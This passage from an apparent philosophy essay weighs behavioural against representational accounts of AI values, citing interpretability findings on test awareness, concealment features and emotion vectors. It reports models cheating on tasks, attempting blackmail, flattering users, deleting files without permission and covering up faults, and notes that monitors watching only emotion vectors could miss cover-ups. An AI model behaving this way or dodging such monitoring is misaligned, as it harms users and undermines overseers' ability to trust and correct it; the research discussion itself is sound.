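The researchers then suppressed the activation patterns associated with test awareness in an early version of the model. If the model had been honest only when it thought it was being tested, this should have exposed a lot of deception. It cooperated more often with people who wanted help doing harm, but deception increased only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Steering can change a disposition as well as reveal one, and the model may still have suspected a test. Even so, a result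 like this is much more likely from a generally honest model than from one that is honest only when tested, so it is stronger evidence of honesty than many more passes on ordinary tests.

Anthropic says it never used feature activations directly as a training signal, which helps preserve their value as evidence. If developers rewarded a model for keeping its concealment features inactive, it might learn to conceal things without activating them. Inactive features would then be nearly as likely in a dishonest model as in an honest one.

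### What emotion vectors add

Emotions are a central part of the dispositional profile of valuing, and language models have internal states with some of the same functions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They computed a vector for each emotion by averaging the activations across its stories and subtracting the average for all the emotions.

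They then had the model choose between pairs of 64 activities and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score lower (−0.74). Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average. On the usual Elo scale, this would raise an activity's chance of being chosen from 50% to about 77%. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered scores by 303 points, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 15%.

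The vectors also affected how often the model flattered users, attempted blackmail and cheated on tasks. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns functional emotions and stress that they don't imply any felt experience. They found no lasting emotional state in the assistant, only representations of whichever emotion was relevant at that point in the text. This is compatible with the model valuing things. A person who values opera is disposed to be disappointed when a performance is cancelled, but isn't constantly disappointed. A model could likewise have a lasting disposition to enter short-lived states.

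The names of these vectors may still be misleading, since vectors named for negative emotions do not always cause bad behaviour. In Mythos Preview, a "desperate" vector became more active as the model repeatedly failed at a task and less active once it found a way to cheat. But in separate experiments, vectors such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model more likely to take destructive actions, like deleting files without permission, while "frustration" and "paranoia" made it stop and think.

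*Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes another explanation, that the model may represent kinds of situation, such as having few options left or a clear way forward. People describe these situations in emotional language, so emotion vectors partly detect them. This would explain why steering Sonnet 4.5 towards desperation made it cheat more without making its writing sound desperate.

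Peiris also suggests a way to test this. Anthropic reported which features were active during the two cover-ups, but not whether the emotion vectors were. If the emotion vectors were inactive while the features for concealment were strongly active, a company that monitored only the emotion vectors for signs of dangerous behaviour would miss cover-ups.

A superficialist needs to know what the "desperate" vector predicts, but does not need to decide whether "desperate" is the right name for it. If the vector represents desperation, calming the shopping assistant should make it lie less when it is about to miss a sales target. If the vector represents a lack of options, calming the assistant may only make its lies sound more relaxed, and the shop would do better to give it an honest alternative, such as another phone to recommend.

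### Does it matter what constitutes valuing?

Both sides can use the worked example with the same numbers, because its hypotheses concern how the assistant would behave. Whether internal structure is part of valuing may still matter in practice, because the two sides might disagree in three kinds of case.

Suppose an assistant stores a representation of deceiving customers the way it usually stores its goals, but would never act or reason on it in any situation. A superficialist will say that the assistant does not value deceiving customers. Representationalists who think a desire must currently play its causal role will agree, but those who think a desire can exist with its usual effects permanently blocked will say that the assistant does desire to deceive customers.

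The superficialist and the representationalist would probably both remove the representation if doing so were easy, since nobody could be certain that it was inactive everywhere, and later training might connect it to the assistant's behaviour. If removal were difficult and they had ruled out these risks, the superficialist would have no reason to remove it. A representationalist who thinks that the desire is real might still do so, perhaps because they object to using an assistant that wants to deceive people. If the blocked desire were harmless, they might also wonder whether leaving it unsatisfied was bad for the assistant, a question that doesn't arise for the superficialist.

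Suppose two assistants would act and think alike in every situation, but one has a single representation of honesty as a goal, while the other has thousands of small habits that together produce the same conduct. A superficialist would say that both value* honesty equally, while a representationalist may say that only the first does.

A customer would have no reason to prefer either assistant, but an inspector who had to certify that assistants valued truth might. A representationalist inspector could refuse to certify the assistant with the habits because no probe found a goal of honesty in it. A superficialist would conclude only that the probe did not work on that assistant. Both inspectors should want to know about the difference before anyone retrained the assistants, because retraining might remove some of the habits and leave others. But the superficialist would say this affects how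 long the assistant's values might last, not whether it has them now.

The third kind of case is the most likely in practice. An assistant has been honest in every conversation anyone has checked, but its internal states resemble those of models that lie when unsupervised, and these states correctly predict that it will lie too. Both sides agree that it does not value truthfulness, or values it much less than its record suggests. The superficialist concludes this because the assistant is disposed to lie, and the representationalist because of the internal state that produces the lies. Before anyone has seen it lie, both should restrict the assistant and test it in the situations where the internal evidence predicts lying.

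The superficialist and the representationalist could disagree if those tests found nothing. If the assistant stayed honest in thousands of unsupervised conversations that it had no reason to think were tests, the superficialist should conclude that the internal states were a false alarm. A representationalist might agree, or might say that the assistant still had a dishonest goal but something was stopping it from acting on it. If nothing would ever lead the assistant to act on that goal, the case would be the same as that of the inactive representation.

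So the dispute has little bearing on whether a shop should trust its AI assistant today. It matters more for certifying AI systems, deciding how to treat a system whose desires might never show in its behavior, and deciding when to stop looking for a hidden value.

### Can superficialism explain away anything?

A critic may object that superficialism has become empty because no possible finding could count against it. Whenever researchers find something inside a model that seems to reveal its values, the superficialist can say that they have found a hidden disposition. For example, a model with a secret goal of deceiving people is disposed to deceive them under some conditions.

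The objection would succeed if any disposition to lie showed that a model doesn't value truthfulness. But almost every model would lie in response to some prompt, and a researcher could make almost any model lie by changing its weights. By that standard, almost no model or person would value truthfulness.

A superficialist who attributes a hidden disposition to a model has to say which conditions would bring it out and what the model would do in them. Researchers can test, for example, the claim that an assistant would lie about a fault if it believed that nobody would check. If they create such situations and the assistant tells the truth, the superficialist has to give up the claim rather than invent more remote conditions to save it. The disposition also has to belong to the whole assistant, not just to one of its layers.

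Because of these limits, some internal findings will reveal nothing about what a model values, however suggestive their labels are. For example, the activations of OLMo's base model distinguished good states from bad ones, but the distinction barely affected the model's choices. A superficialist therefore has to deny that the activations alone show that it preferred the good states. Someone who always found a disposition to match the label would be inferring the model's values from the label, and so would not be defending superficialism.

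Superficialism also implies that two beings alike in everything they would do, think and feel must value the same things, whereas deep accounts allow their values to differ. No experiment could show that such a difference is impossible, because the two beings would pass and fail all the same tests. But superficialism's claim has consequences that people can reject. Suppose the severely depressed mother's illness lifted completely, and she still felt nothing for her children, did nothing for them and never would, with no other condition to excuse her. A superficialist must say that she no longer values them, even if a brain scan showed that the structure that once made her love them was still intact.
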